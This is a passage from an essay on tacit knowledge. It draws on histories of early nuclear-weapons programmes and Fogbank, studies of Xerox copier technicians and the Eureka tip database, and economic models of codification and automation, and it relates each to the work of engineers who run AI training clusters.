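The Soviet programme comes closest to a test of whether documents alone are enough to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for the first design centre, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and by Khariton's account his staff had to repeat "all the same calculations and experiments". Many of the worst problems were in production rather than physics, so the project brought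 in experienced engineers to run production.

The Soviet team had stolen documents that described a working device in detail, yet it took as long as the people who had invented the device. The team may have repeated some of the work out of caution, since it would presumably have wanted to check them. The documents did save the team some work, because they gave it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

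British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. Under an agreement with the Americans, they had left the written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the components and explain the principles, but they were much less sure how to make things. More than twenty of them had worked in many different divisions, but even together they hadn't seen everything. A 1944 plan had assumed fewer than 400 staff for all atomic energy research. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British had set out to copy the American design, but they changed it along the way.

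The Soviets, working from documents without personal contact, built a bomb in a year less than the British, who had personal contact but few documents. But Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while the British project had less money and had to compete with other parts of government for skilled staff, so the difference in time doesn't show that documents were more useful than contact.

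All these countries also had to produce the nuclear material, a huge industrial task, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore's case avoids this problem because the laboratory could use the existing American stock of material. Its staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations between the laboratories were bad. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so these failures may show the difficulty of trying something new rather than the limits of learning from documents.

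First nuclear tests outside the United States, by contrast, all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong claim that the knowledge is local. The Soviet Union, France and China succeeded without extensive contact with experienced designers. Chinese staff remembered the Soviet designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". So the skill didn't have to pass from person to person. A country could develop it again with several years and hundreds or thousands of people. Nobody in Collins's laser study had built a working laser from documents alone, but no university department could have spent as much on the problem as a government.

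Evidence from the later, covert programmes is thinner. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

Tacit knowledge may also matter less once a country has its first weapon. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. Britain took five, the Soviet Union four and China three, though France took eight.

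### Buying the skill in a machine

The record of the 1940s and 1950s may be a poor guide to later programmes because machines and software came to do some of the work that people did then. During the war, a group of women at Los Alamos, many of them married to the scientists, spent weeks on calculations with hand-operated machines, each doing a single operation such as multiplying or cubing. Computers later took over this work entirely. By the 1990s, a government could buy many of the machines and some of the software that the first programmes had to create themselves.

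Iraq's nuclear-weapons programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had plenty of money, a fairly large technically trained workforce and a thorough collection of published knowledge, and it bought much of the equipment it needed. By the Gulf War of 1991 it still hadn't produced a weapon, and according to one assessment its great weakness was "lack of skilled personnel". MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that users of packaged technology still need tacit knowledge of their own. That is plausible, but Iraq's failure is weak evidence for it, because it is a single case and an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced Iraq onto a harder route to the nuclear material.

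### Uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, contrary to a common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense" if design stopped for perhaps two generations and no one new learned from the existing designers. The diagrams and reports would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like the original invention rather than simply copy from the files.

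MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this in several ways. Everyone would still know that the weapons are possible, which would encourage people to keep going after early failures. Britain's success in 1952, for example, helped persuade France that the task was not too big for it. Related skills would survive in civilian industry and other military work. With no direct evidence either way, they also couldn't rule out that a crude weapon might take less skill than past programmes used. They expect the loss of tacit knowledge to slow rearmament, perhaps enough for other countries to notice it, but they don't think this loss could replace controls on nuclear material or efforts to persuade governments that they are safer without the weapons.

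Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people. That loss is also a problem for those who hope that disarmed states could deter each other by being ready to rearm. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle?*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes the analyst Christopher Ford's warning that such skills "can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

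Countries that keep their weapons could also lose the knowledge by accident. Laboratories that no longer test must still decide whether an ageing weapon or a replacement part is good enough, and each year fewer of their staff have ever taken part in a test. The United States experienced this briefly when it stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some senior people left, and the laboratories relied more on their computer programs. One interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, one test showed that the staff had severely underestimated some effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons.

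The computer programs used to design weapons were just as incomplete before the moratorium on nuclear testing, but afterward fewer people knew how far to distrust them. When 22 current and former leaders of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss the laboratory's future, one expected "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

### Skill spread over a whole organization

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about designers. In a 2007 reply, Benjamin Sims argued that the skill is spread over many specialties and that coordinating them is itself a skill, which Sims discussed as "transactional knowledge". Sims also argued that the laboratories' practices changed rather than vanished when testing ended.

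The earlier study contains a good deal of evidence for the point about coordination. British scientists had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, but when they returned home they still couldn't put the whole job together. The system for handling damaged parts works only if someone at the plant knows which scratches to report and someone at the laboratory knows what the part has to do. An organization would not get this knowledge by hiring the best designer in the country.

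It is harder to judge whether practice has merely changed. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), an issue of its in-house magazine, reports that in September 2025 scientists repeated a type of experiment that the facility had last carried out in 2007. Anna Llobet, one of its leaders, had worked on the new series since 2016 and said that such work required "the integration of cross-disciplinary expertise and extensive coordination". Another experiment took eight years from start to finish. These accounts suggest that the staff are still learning by doing difficult work together, as Sims would expect, although a laboratory magazine will naturally present such projects as triumphs of persistence. But without full tests, nobody can check whether the new judgment is as good as the old.

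### Fogbank

Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads, is often cited as an example of lost knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, needed more of it for a refurbishment programme that began in 2000. Production had stopped in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained. Auditors for the US Congress reported in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make the material because it had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost all the experts had retired or left.

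A few months later, NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it, in a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It blamed the normal difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made this harder. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since an organization can have a recipe and still have nobody who can make it work. NNSA also had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring.

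Much of the delay came from management. NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the biggest risks, and planned two years for relearning the process in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. In the meantime NNSA had moved money away from the pilot plant, where staff later learned that certain techniques strongly affected quality. It had also dropped work on an alternative material, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own report on an earlier refurbishment, NNSA warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

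In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on the alternative material, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, so the final problem took about a year to solve once it became a priority.

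None of this proves that the original makers had unrecognized knowledge. The best hint that they did is in *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico about *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal. The note sums up the technical lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" If the makers had relied on an impurity without knowing that it mattered, this would be a clear case of unrecognized knowledge, and better records of what they thought they were doing might not have helped. Neither GAO nor NNSA mentions an impurity, but they agree that experienced people left and that this made the work harder.

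Nuclear Watch New Mexico complains that people used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, and takes the recovery as proof that existing programmes are good enough.

Another plant left much better records. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, staff at the now-closed Rocky Flats Plant documented every production process in detail, and Los Alamos still uses those documents. The laboratory has also built an AI system that can search more than two million weapons documents. The team began by interviewing experts and mapping the connections between concepts, but this was slow, and they calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index everything. Language models now write summaries and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Even so, the head of the division in charge of the records describes a "deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge" for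 lessons that no manual or database contains.

### How far clusters resemble weapons laboratories

Engineers who run clusters also discover some problems only at full scale. Lablup's storage bottleneck, for example, did not appear in small tests. A trial on the whole cluster uses expensive machines that could be training a model. Like the weapons designers, engineers have to decide how far to trust predictions from smaller tests and simplified models. Both groups rely on many specialties, so Sims's point about coordination applies to clusters too.

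Differences between supposedly identical parts can cause problems in both nuclear weapons and AI training. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how suppliers close, materials change and different people take over, so two weapons of the same design may differ in practice. Engineers at Tencent noticed one GPU running slower than others that were supposed to be identical and had to decide whether the difference mattered, much as a weapons designer had to decide whether a scratch mattered.

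Cluster engineers get far more practice than weapons designers, who might wait years for a proposal to reach a test. At the failure rate Meta reports, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 2,400 failures in 30 days. Most of these are probably routine, and the first run on a new kind of cluster is still rare. But an engineer can learn a lot from so many failures, and so might an AI system with access to the records.

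AI training also leaves much better records than nuclear-weapons work did. A designer explained that a nuclear test gave only "the sum of what happened over a period of time", so several different models could fit the same result. Instruments inside the weapon would have stopped it from working. The time per training step also combines the work of thousands of machines into one number, but engineers can supplement it with measurements from each GPU. Clusters produce logs automatically, whereas someone in the 1980s had to choose to write down how to make Fogbank. The logs show what the machines did and which commands people typed, though they may not show why an engineer ignored one alert and acted on another.

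AI engineers also move more freely than nuclear-weapons designers did. Governments tried to keep those designers from taking their skills abroad, and most later weapons programmes had to manage without them. A company new to large-scale training can often hire people who have done it before, so losing skills during a long break in the work is a much smaller danger for the industry than for a single company whose engineers leave.

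## Workplace studies of repair technicians and on-call engineers

Engineers who look after a training cluster spend much of their time on machines that have worked before, so their job is closer to repair than to that of laser builders and weapons designers, who were trying to make something work for the first time. By 1984 Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), was studying the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. Orr's *Talking about Machines* (2016, first published in 1996) describes how the technicians talked about their work and how much their success depended on that talk. Orr had worked in technical support and took Xerox's training on one of the copiers, so he could follow their jargon-heavy conversations.

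### Why the manuals failed on odd faults

As Orr and Crowfoot explain in *Design by Anecdote* (1992), Xerox's official position was that technicians only had to know how to read and how to use hand tools, and that they would follow the service manual for everything else. The manual's diagnostic procedures were decision trees in which the technician ran a test and, depending on the result, replaced a part or turned to another tree.

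In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand traces these manuals to the 1970s. After the Vietnam War, fewer technicians came to Xerox with military training, so the company planned to hire less skilled people. It put plain instructions in the manuals in place of explanations of how the copiers worked. Xerox soon dropped the hiring plan but kept the manuals. The technicians thought little of them but trusted the schematic diagrams, which showed how the systems inside a copier were connected and helped them reason about causes. Their complaint was therefore about documents that left out the reasons, and it is weaker evidence about how useful a better manual could have been.

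Even a better manual would probably have left out some failures, because the engineers who wrote it had to predict how machines would fail in customers' offices. The copier that Orr studied most was designed by Xerox to make fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times as many. Customers also caused about half of the problems by misusing the machines, for example by loading paper with the curl the wrong way up.

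One story Orr recorded concerns the dicorotron, a part that controls an electric field used in copying. A short circuit in the dicorotron used to burn out a circuit board. After Xerox improved the board to survive the short, the machine instead crashed and displayed error code E053, which indicated a blown circuit breaker. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace but didn't mention dicorotrons. If someone kept running the machine until it crashed, a second code, F066, occasionally appeared, and the manual's entry for that code led straight to the faulty part. The technician who told the story had spent four hours on the problem with a colleague.

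Nothing in this story is hard to put into words. Once the two of them had solved the problem, a single sentence in the manual would have saved the next technician the four hours. The manual was wrong because Xerox had changed the machine in a way that protected the board but also removed the sign people used to recognize the fault. The rerouting at Amazon similarly hid the dead network adapter.

### Stories over breakfast

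Some faults took more than a single missing piece of information to fix. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *Balancing Act*, retell a case in which a newly installed copier had never worked properly and gave a different error message each time it failed. Following the procedure for each message didn't help. The technician called in a specialist, who was baffled too. They spent the afternoon repeatedly running the machine until it crashed, noting its state each time and telling each other about similar faults they had seen. Late in the day they found an explanation that fit both the readings and the stories, and worked out how to fix the machine. Their solution then spread through the rest of the group.

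Technicians worked alone most of the day, but they talked about copiers over breakfast, lunch and coffee. Their "war stories", as they called them, were never about routine faults. Orr and Crowfoot argue that a story is useful because it gives the facts about a machine together with the situation in which they were true, so a listener can judge whether they apply to another machine. The stories also earned the tellers respect. Nobody else had seen the repair, so a technician who wanted credit had to tell others about it. This gave technicians a much better incentive to share what they knew than the laser laboratories had.

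Part of the skill was knowing where to look. One technician began a visit by going through the customer's wastepaper bin, because people throw away the bad copies and keep the good ones. The discarded copies showed a different fault from the one the customer had reported. Imbue's engineers similarly looked for missing log messages.

Technicians disliked "shotgunning", which meant replacing parts until the fault went away, because it fixed the machine without teaching anyone anything. Cluster engineers have a stronger reason to do it, because thousands of healthy GPUs may be waiting while they look for a cause. It often makes sense to remove the suspect machine at once so the run can continue, and diagnose it later if there is time. Engineers probably learn less this way.

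Orr explains convincingly how technicians solved hard problems, but his study can't show how much of their skill came from the stories. He studied a group of about a dozen, and nobody compared them with technicians who kept to themselves. Many had grown up taking things apart, and half had studied technical subjects at junior colleges.

A Xerox project in Colorado suggests that technicians can get much of the benefit of being in the same room by talking at a distance. In the early 1990s, after a district manager saw a furnace repairer chatting with colleagues by portable radio, Xerox gave radios to five groups of copier technicians. The technicians had mainly wanted an alternative to borrowing customers' telephones. After six months, they said that the radios helped them diagnose faults and train newcomers, and that a typed message couldn't convey the stress in someone's voice. This evidence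 is testimony from technicians who liked the radios, whereas Xerox's head office wanted evidence of savings in dollars.

### A database of tips

In 1991, researchers at Xerox PARC showed some technicians an AI program for diagnosing copier faults, which the researchers had spent years building. The technicians thought it was ingenious but not much use, since it covered only common faults that they already knew how to fix. Such a program would be more useful on a cluster, where it could save minutes in which thousands of GPUs stand idle. The researchers decided to collect the technicians' own solutions instead, in a shared database called Eureka. It started in France and eventually reached all of Xerox's roughly 25,000 technicians.

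Each entry, or tip, described a problem, its cause and its solution. A technician first took a suggestion to a local expert, and they improved it together. Other technicians and engineers then reviewed it, removed duplicates and called in specialists to settle disputes. Xerox offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system feared people would then write too many bad ones. They asked for the author's name on each tip instead. One tip about paper jams contradicts the official training on which way up to load a certain paper, and ends with the author's name, employee number and an invitation to ask questions.

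The best evidence that Eureka worked comes from an early French trial described by Brand. Researchers trained 40 technicians to use it and compared them with 40 similar technicians who didn't have it. After two months, the Eureka group's parts costs and service times were about 10 percent lower, with no significant difference on the other measures. The trial was short and the people running it had built the system, but it had a comparison group. Later reports from Canada put savings at 5 to 8 percent.

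The most quoted figure, for Eureka's total savings, is weaker evidence. In 2000, Brown and Duguid, who both worked with PARC, put the savings at $100 million. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, give "over $100M" for a dozen years of operation from 1994. It would be odd if Eureka had saved almost nothing after 2000, so the figure is probably a rough company estimate rather than a measurement.

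Eureka is good evidence that people can write down much of what they had passed on only by talking. In Brazil, an engineer was about to replace a machine for about $40,000 when he found a tip from a technician in Montreal and replaced a 50-cent fuse instead. The tip worked without a visit or a telephone call. But the engineer already knew copiers well, and a tip that names a part doesn't help someone who can't find or test that part.

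The database also depended on technicians' willingness to write down what they knew, and they had reasons not to. One veteran suggested a better way to install a machine, but Xerox published the idea under the name of the person who had taken his call, and he never submitted another. Another technician hid a private sheet of tips from quality inspectors because the company equated good service with following the manual. In France, according to destinationCRM, technicians were unwilling to share tips because Xerox judged their district against the others. In Collins's terms, this is concealed knowledge. The technicians hid most of it from their own employer, so a better template would not have brought it out.

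Trust mattered for readers as well. Technicians tended to doubt anything from head office until colleagues had confirmed it. In Canada, a respected specialist trained the other specialists, who trained everyone else. For the American launch in 1998, Xerox sent managers a training program on disc but provided no hands-on instruction, and use of the system spread very slowly. The difference in training may not fully explain this, because American managers had also insisted on a web browser that caused months of technical trouble. But the developers had expected a launch without training from peers to go badly, and had proposed sending experienced users round the country.

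Cox's *Reproducing Knowledge* (2007) compares Orr's account with later ones and argues that the tips preserved only the more convenient part of what the technicians knew. The database had no place for the history of a particular machine, ways of handling a particular customer, or two people working out an answer together. Cox adds that Xerox sold a product based on Eureka, and that a public relations firm had advised the company to use PARC's research to improve its image. Cox worked only from published accounts and doesn't deny that Eureka saved money. The criticism is best taken as a warning about the success story, in which technicians' informal talk becomes a database that managers can buy.

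A tip in Eureka could help thousands of technicians who serviced the same model. A tip about one company's cluster may have a few dozen readers, and the company may replace the cluster within a few years, so writing and checking the tip is harder to justify. But one cluster contains thousands of copies of the same machine, and a fault in one of them will probably turn up in others.

### Learning to be on call

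Engineers who run large computing systems take turns being on call to respond to failures, day or night. Newcomers can prepare by shadowing a colleague's shifts, reading postmortems (written accounts of a failure, its cause and its repair), and handling failures that colleagues stage. Photocopier technicians did versions of some of these things, so Orr's findings suggest what those practices can teach.

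A postmortem is close to a written war story. Orr noticed that technicians told their stories very briefly, but filled in details when a listener looked confused. The writer of a postmortem can't see the reader's face and has to guess what needs explaining. A staged failure lets a newcomer practise on something like the E053 fault without waiting for it to occur, but someone has to know about a fault before they can stage it. A newcomer who shadows an engineer may see faults nobody has seen before, and can ask why the engineer ignored one reading and acted on another. What the newcomer learns depends on what breaks, though a large cluster fails often enough to give them plenty to watch.

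Saladi and Bray (2023), in *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer*, describe a cluster of 16,000 GPUs that a small team in several locations built and ran. Its software engineers and production engineers, who keep systems running, worked as one team, and they discovered some of their monitoring needs only while supporting large training runs. A newcomer to a team like this can't overhear much, so the Colorado technicians' radios may be a better comparison than the breakfasts, though this is a guess based on photocopier repair. Someone would have to spend months with such a team, as Orr did with technicians, to find out how it teaches people.

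Some research has measured the value of sitting near coworkers, though for software engineers in general. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company that closed its offices and later called people back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat with experienced ones, and later wrote better code. They were also more likely to leave for better jobs, which gives a company a reason to teach them less than would be good for the industry.

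### Paying for expertise with routine work

If newcomers learn by doing routine work beside experts, a company that automates that work may later have fewer good experts. Ide's economic model of this problem assumes that people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs a project made up of many routine tasks. Machines do some of the tasks and novices do the rest. By working on the project, a novice acquires exactly the expert's level of skill and then takes on novices in turn.

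Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no money. They can't borrow it either, because a lender can't verify that someone has acquired tacit knowledge, and can't repossess it if the borrower defaults. So they work for low wages instead. Since wages can't fall below zero, the very best experts have more applicants than places.

Let N be the number of tasks in a project and I the number that machines do. Each expert who runs a project then takes on N − I novices, which Ide assumes is more than one. Novices and experts are equally numerous, so there are only enough novices for the most skilled experts, and the skills of the least skilled die out. In the long run output grows each generation by the factor

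1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how far the top experts stand above everyone else. Growth comes from copying the best people, and the more novices each of them trains, the faster it goes.

Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each active expert trains 1.7 novices (the model allows fractions), so the top 59 percent of experts can train every novice, and output grows by about 30 percent a generation. If machines take over another 0.5 of a task, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and the top 83 percent of experts run projects. Every novice still has a job, but some learn from experts who previously would not have taught anyone, and growth falls to about 10 percent a generation.

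Output still jumps at first, to about 68 percent above what it would have been without the automation, because in the same example machines are twice as productive as novices and more experts are at work. The ratio of output to that baseline then falls by 16 percent each generation. By the third generation after the change, output is very slightly below the baseline, and it falls further behind from then on. Ide discounts the future as if a generation lasted about ten years, so the reversal would take around thirty years.

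The best experts cause this loss unintentionally. Working beside one of them greatly benefits the novice and everyone the novice later teaches, but the most the novice can offer in return is to work for free. The expert therefore compares the machine only with the novice's labour, and chooses the machine. If people care enough about the future, the total loss outweighs the gain from using the machine.

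None of these numbers is estimated from data. The model also assumes that novices gain expertise only by working with an expert, which a sceptic would dispute, though Ide relaxes this in an appendix by letting people also improve on their own. The conclusion can reverse if automation saves experts so much time that they run more projects, since the best of them may then work with more novices than before, which raises growth. New kinds of work that need people have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the more pessimistic conclusion, citing a study in which companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other companies and left senior employment unchanged. Ide acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked whether the displaced juniors ended up with worse teachers.

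For a training cluster, the routine work would include tracking down ordinary faults. The tool at Ant Group that cut this job from days to minutes also removed a chance for newcomers to sit beside someone good at it. Whether this matters depends on how much people learn from fixing ordinary faults. Orr's technicians found these faults too dull to talk about, but they had all fixed many of them.

### When the experts' judgment goes into the tool

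*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) starts from a different model, by Caosun and Aral, in which a manager can rationally have a worker use AI so heavily that the worker's own skill declines. Catrinescu extends the model to a firm with junior and senior workers. In this version, AI takes over a growing share of the firm's tasks as people codify the knowledge behind them, partly through the corrections seniors make while using AI.

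Catrinescu's main assumption is that the tacit skill in an AI tool originally came from people practising without the tool, on work where the result mattered, and that using the tool displaces this practice. Catrinescu also assumes a rate at which companies adopt AI, and has no measurement of how fast tacit knowledge becomes codified, although much of the outcome depends on that speed.

Under these assumptions, the model forecasts that demand for juniors falls at first, reaching its lowest point in 2027. It then recovers because juniors with AI can do work that used to need a senior, and juniors' share of the workforce rises from 58 to 66 percent by 2035. But these juniors spend their time on tasks that AI covers, and that work doesn't turn them into seniors, so from 2032 the firm has fewer seniors than it needs. Output falls by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050, a loss small enough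 that a manager could easily miss it, while the firm's capacity for work that AI can't do falls much more. The dates are only as reliable as the assumed rates.

The measurements that Catrinescu collects fit the predicted fall in demand for juniors. Payroll records show that by June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. These data can't show whether the recovery or the shortage of seniors will follow.

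A little evidence also suggests that skill declines when people rely on AI. In colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time before an AI detection system came into routine use and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. This before-and-after comparison covers a few months and concerns experienced doctors getting worse, not beginners failing to learn.

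Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, was once something like a public Eureka. It received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models and sped up after they became popular. Text from the site helped to train the first models, and people who can ask a model have less reason to write for the site. A company's engineers could likewise stop adding to its internal tips if they put their questions to an AI system and nobody records what they learn when its answers are wrong.

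Catrinescu proposes that firms give juniors work that the tools don't cover and hold them responsible for it. On a cluster, that could mean letting a newcomer handle a case like the slow GPU that Tencent's monitoring missed, and decide whether to stop the job. A wrong decision would be expensive, so an experienced engineer would probably have to supervise, which would take up the time the tool was supposed to save.

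## Arguments over whether tacit knowledge can be written down or held by a machine

Once Xerox gave copier technicians a database and a reason to use it, they wrote down a good deal that they had previously only told one another. Some economists think most tacit knowledge is similar, in that people could write it down but haven't because it isn't worth the trouble. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) presented this view in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* as a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge.

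### Knowledge that isn't worth writing down

Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes how Cowan and colleagues sort knowledge by whether the group that uses it has a codebook, an accepted reference for interpreting documents and settling arguments. Some knowledge is already in a codebook. Other knowledge is impossible to put into words, and they set this aside as "not very interesting". They concentrate on knowledge that people could put into words but apparently haven't.

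Sometimes a codebook exists, but the group knows it so well that nobody opens it unless they disagree or someone's memory fails. An observer who never sees anyone consult a manual may decide that the skill is tacit, and Cowan and colleagues think many studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake. An engineer who read Imbue's guide two years ago and now recognizes a bad link on sight would look just like one who learned to do so while on call. The criticism doesn't fit the laser study, because the people who put the capacitor on the bench had no forgotten manual that told them to keep the lead short.

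Cowan and colleagues say that where there really is no codebook, the choice to write one depends on "the perceived costs and benefits". *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides the work into building a model of the subject, creating a language for it and writing the messages. On a new kind of cluster, engineers may have to do all three, because nobody has yet identified or named the typical faults. Afterwards someone has to keep the text up to date.

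For a single runbook entry, the rule comes to this:

n · s · T > F + u · T

Here n is the number of times a month that engineers use the entry, and s is the effort it saves them each time. T is the number of months before a change to the cluster makes the entry useless. F is the effort of working out and writing the entry, and u is the monthly effort of keeping it up to date.

In an invented example, an entry takes 40 hours to write and an hour a month to maintain. The fault turns up twice a month and the entry saves three hours each time, so the team gains a net five hours a month and makes up the writing time after eight months. If the company replaces its network software after six months, the team has spent 46 hours on the entry to save 36, and would have done better not to write it. If the team had left it unwritten for that reason, an outsider would find a skill passed on only by word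 of mouth, even though it could have been written down.

The result is very different if the fault stops the whole run. Suppose, again with invented prices, that each of 4,000 GPUs costs $2 an hour and an engineer costs $150 an hour. Three idle hours cost $24,000 and writing the entry costs $6,000, so the entry pays for itself the first time anyone uses it. The cost of writing is therefore a poor explanation for why a fault like this is missing from the runbook. Perhaps nobody expected the fault to come back, or nobody could say how they had found it. The company may also have preferred not to write it down because, as Kimble points out, written knowledge is easier for rivals to copy.

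Cowan and Foray thought in 1997 that new technology was already making codification cheaper. If a language model drafts the entry in the first example from the team's chat messages and an engineer spends only five hours checking it, the team recovers the time spent on it after one month instead of eight.

A weakness of the rule is that it can explain any gap, since an economist can always say that people didn't think the missing knowledge was worth writing down. A better test would be to make writing easier or more rewarding and see what people still don't write down. Xerox more or less did this with Eureka, and the tips support the economists. But the database had no place for some of what the technicians knew, so its gaps don't show which knowledge is impossible to write down.

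Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that any discussion of codification has to separate knowledge about the world, or know-what, from skill, or know-how. They also argued that most useful knowledge is a mixture of the two and loses something when people codify it. Under Amazon's written policy for slow machines, for example, operators wait for the next checkpoint if a slowdown is moderate and sustained. That rule is know-what, but judging after ten minutes whether a slowdown will last takes know-how that the operator must already have. The saving s in the inequality therefore depends on the reader, since an entry that saves a veteran three hours may save a newcomer nothing.

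According to Kimble, Cowan and colleagues concede that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third. Johnson and colleagues also accuse them of assuming that codification is always progress. This seems a little unfair, because Cowan and colleagues warned that too much codification can tie an organization to obsolete ideas. But they can't show how many skills are impossible to put into words, because they set such skills aside at the start.

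### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Collins was more interested in what the economists had set aside. The five kinds of knowledge in his sapphire study describe what a visit can pass on. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* instead sorts tacit knowledge by why it is tacit. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers, restates this scheme.

Collins says relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It includes two items from his earlier list, concealed knowledge and mismatched salience. He thinks that it was a large part of what the laser builders knew, and that people can make it explicit fairly easily, at least a bit at a time.

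Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the nature of the human body and brain. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber (2013) gives the example of walking, which people can do without being able to list the muscle contractions involved. Collins holds that someone could in principle make this knowledge explicit too.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins says nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may find a way tomorrow. He gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how imperfect the bread can be and still be acceptable. Most skills combine all three kinds of tacit knowledge, and the three kinds feel the same to the learner.

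Cluster engineers do most of their work through a screen, so they need little manual skill once bring-up is over. But Collins counts the brain as part of the body, so recognizing a bad link from the look of a graph would be somatic tacit knowledge. His scheme allows for software that reads graphs as well as an engineer does.

The secrecy and specialization of cluster teams suggest that a large share of what they know is relational knowledge. If so, patient questioning should bring most of it out. Lablup's storage bottleneck, which five organizations diagnosed together, fits this prediction.

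Collective knowledge would matter more for decisions than for diagnosis. Whether a loss of 3 to 4 percent is acceptable is much like the baker's question. The answer depends on who is waiting for the model and how close the deadline is, and it can change overnight even if the readings don't. Amazon's thresholds of 10 and 20 percent capture some of this judgment. If Collins is right, a team that follows such thresholds strictly will sometimes stop a run that everyone in the company knows it should have left alone, and adding more thresholds won't completely solve the problem.

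Taber doubts both ends of this scheme. If an engineer knows a trick and doesn't tell a newcomer, then on Taber's view the engineer has explicit knowledge and the newcomer is ignorant, so neither has tacit knowledge. Taber also argues that people with the collective kind must be picking up cues about what is appropriate, and thinks someone could in principle write those cues down and program them into a machine. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. Taber's point about cues is serious. Collins qualifies his claim with "as far as we can foresee", which makes it a forecast rather than a proof, and he has no measure of how much of a skill is collective.

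### From rules to examples

People have long argued about whether a machine could have such knowledge. Lowney (2026), in *Rise of the Machine*, lists skills and society among the things people have proposed as making humans special, and cites both Hubert Dreyfus and Collins. Dreyfus, a philosopher, emphasized skill, arguing in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts respond to a situation from practice and with a body, without consulting rules, so a program made of rules would not match them. Collins emphasized society, arguing that a program lacks what a group's members take for granted because it hasn't grown up in any group.

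Dreyfus and Collins also took part in a published exchange with the philosopher Evan Selinger. According to the abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Selinger thought Collins had underestimated the importance of the body, and challenged him to show how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Language models are now fluent without bodies, which favours Collins's view that language alone can carry a lot of expertise, though it doesn't settle how people learn. Collins offered his own case as evidence, claiming to understand gravitational-wave physics as a fluent outsider without using its mathematics.

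The old argument against rule-following programs is that someone has to state the rules, and experts can't do so. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, which learn from examples, as face-recognition software does.

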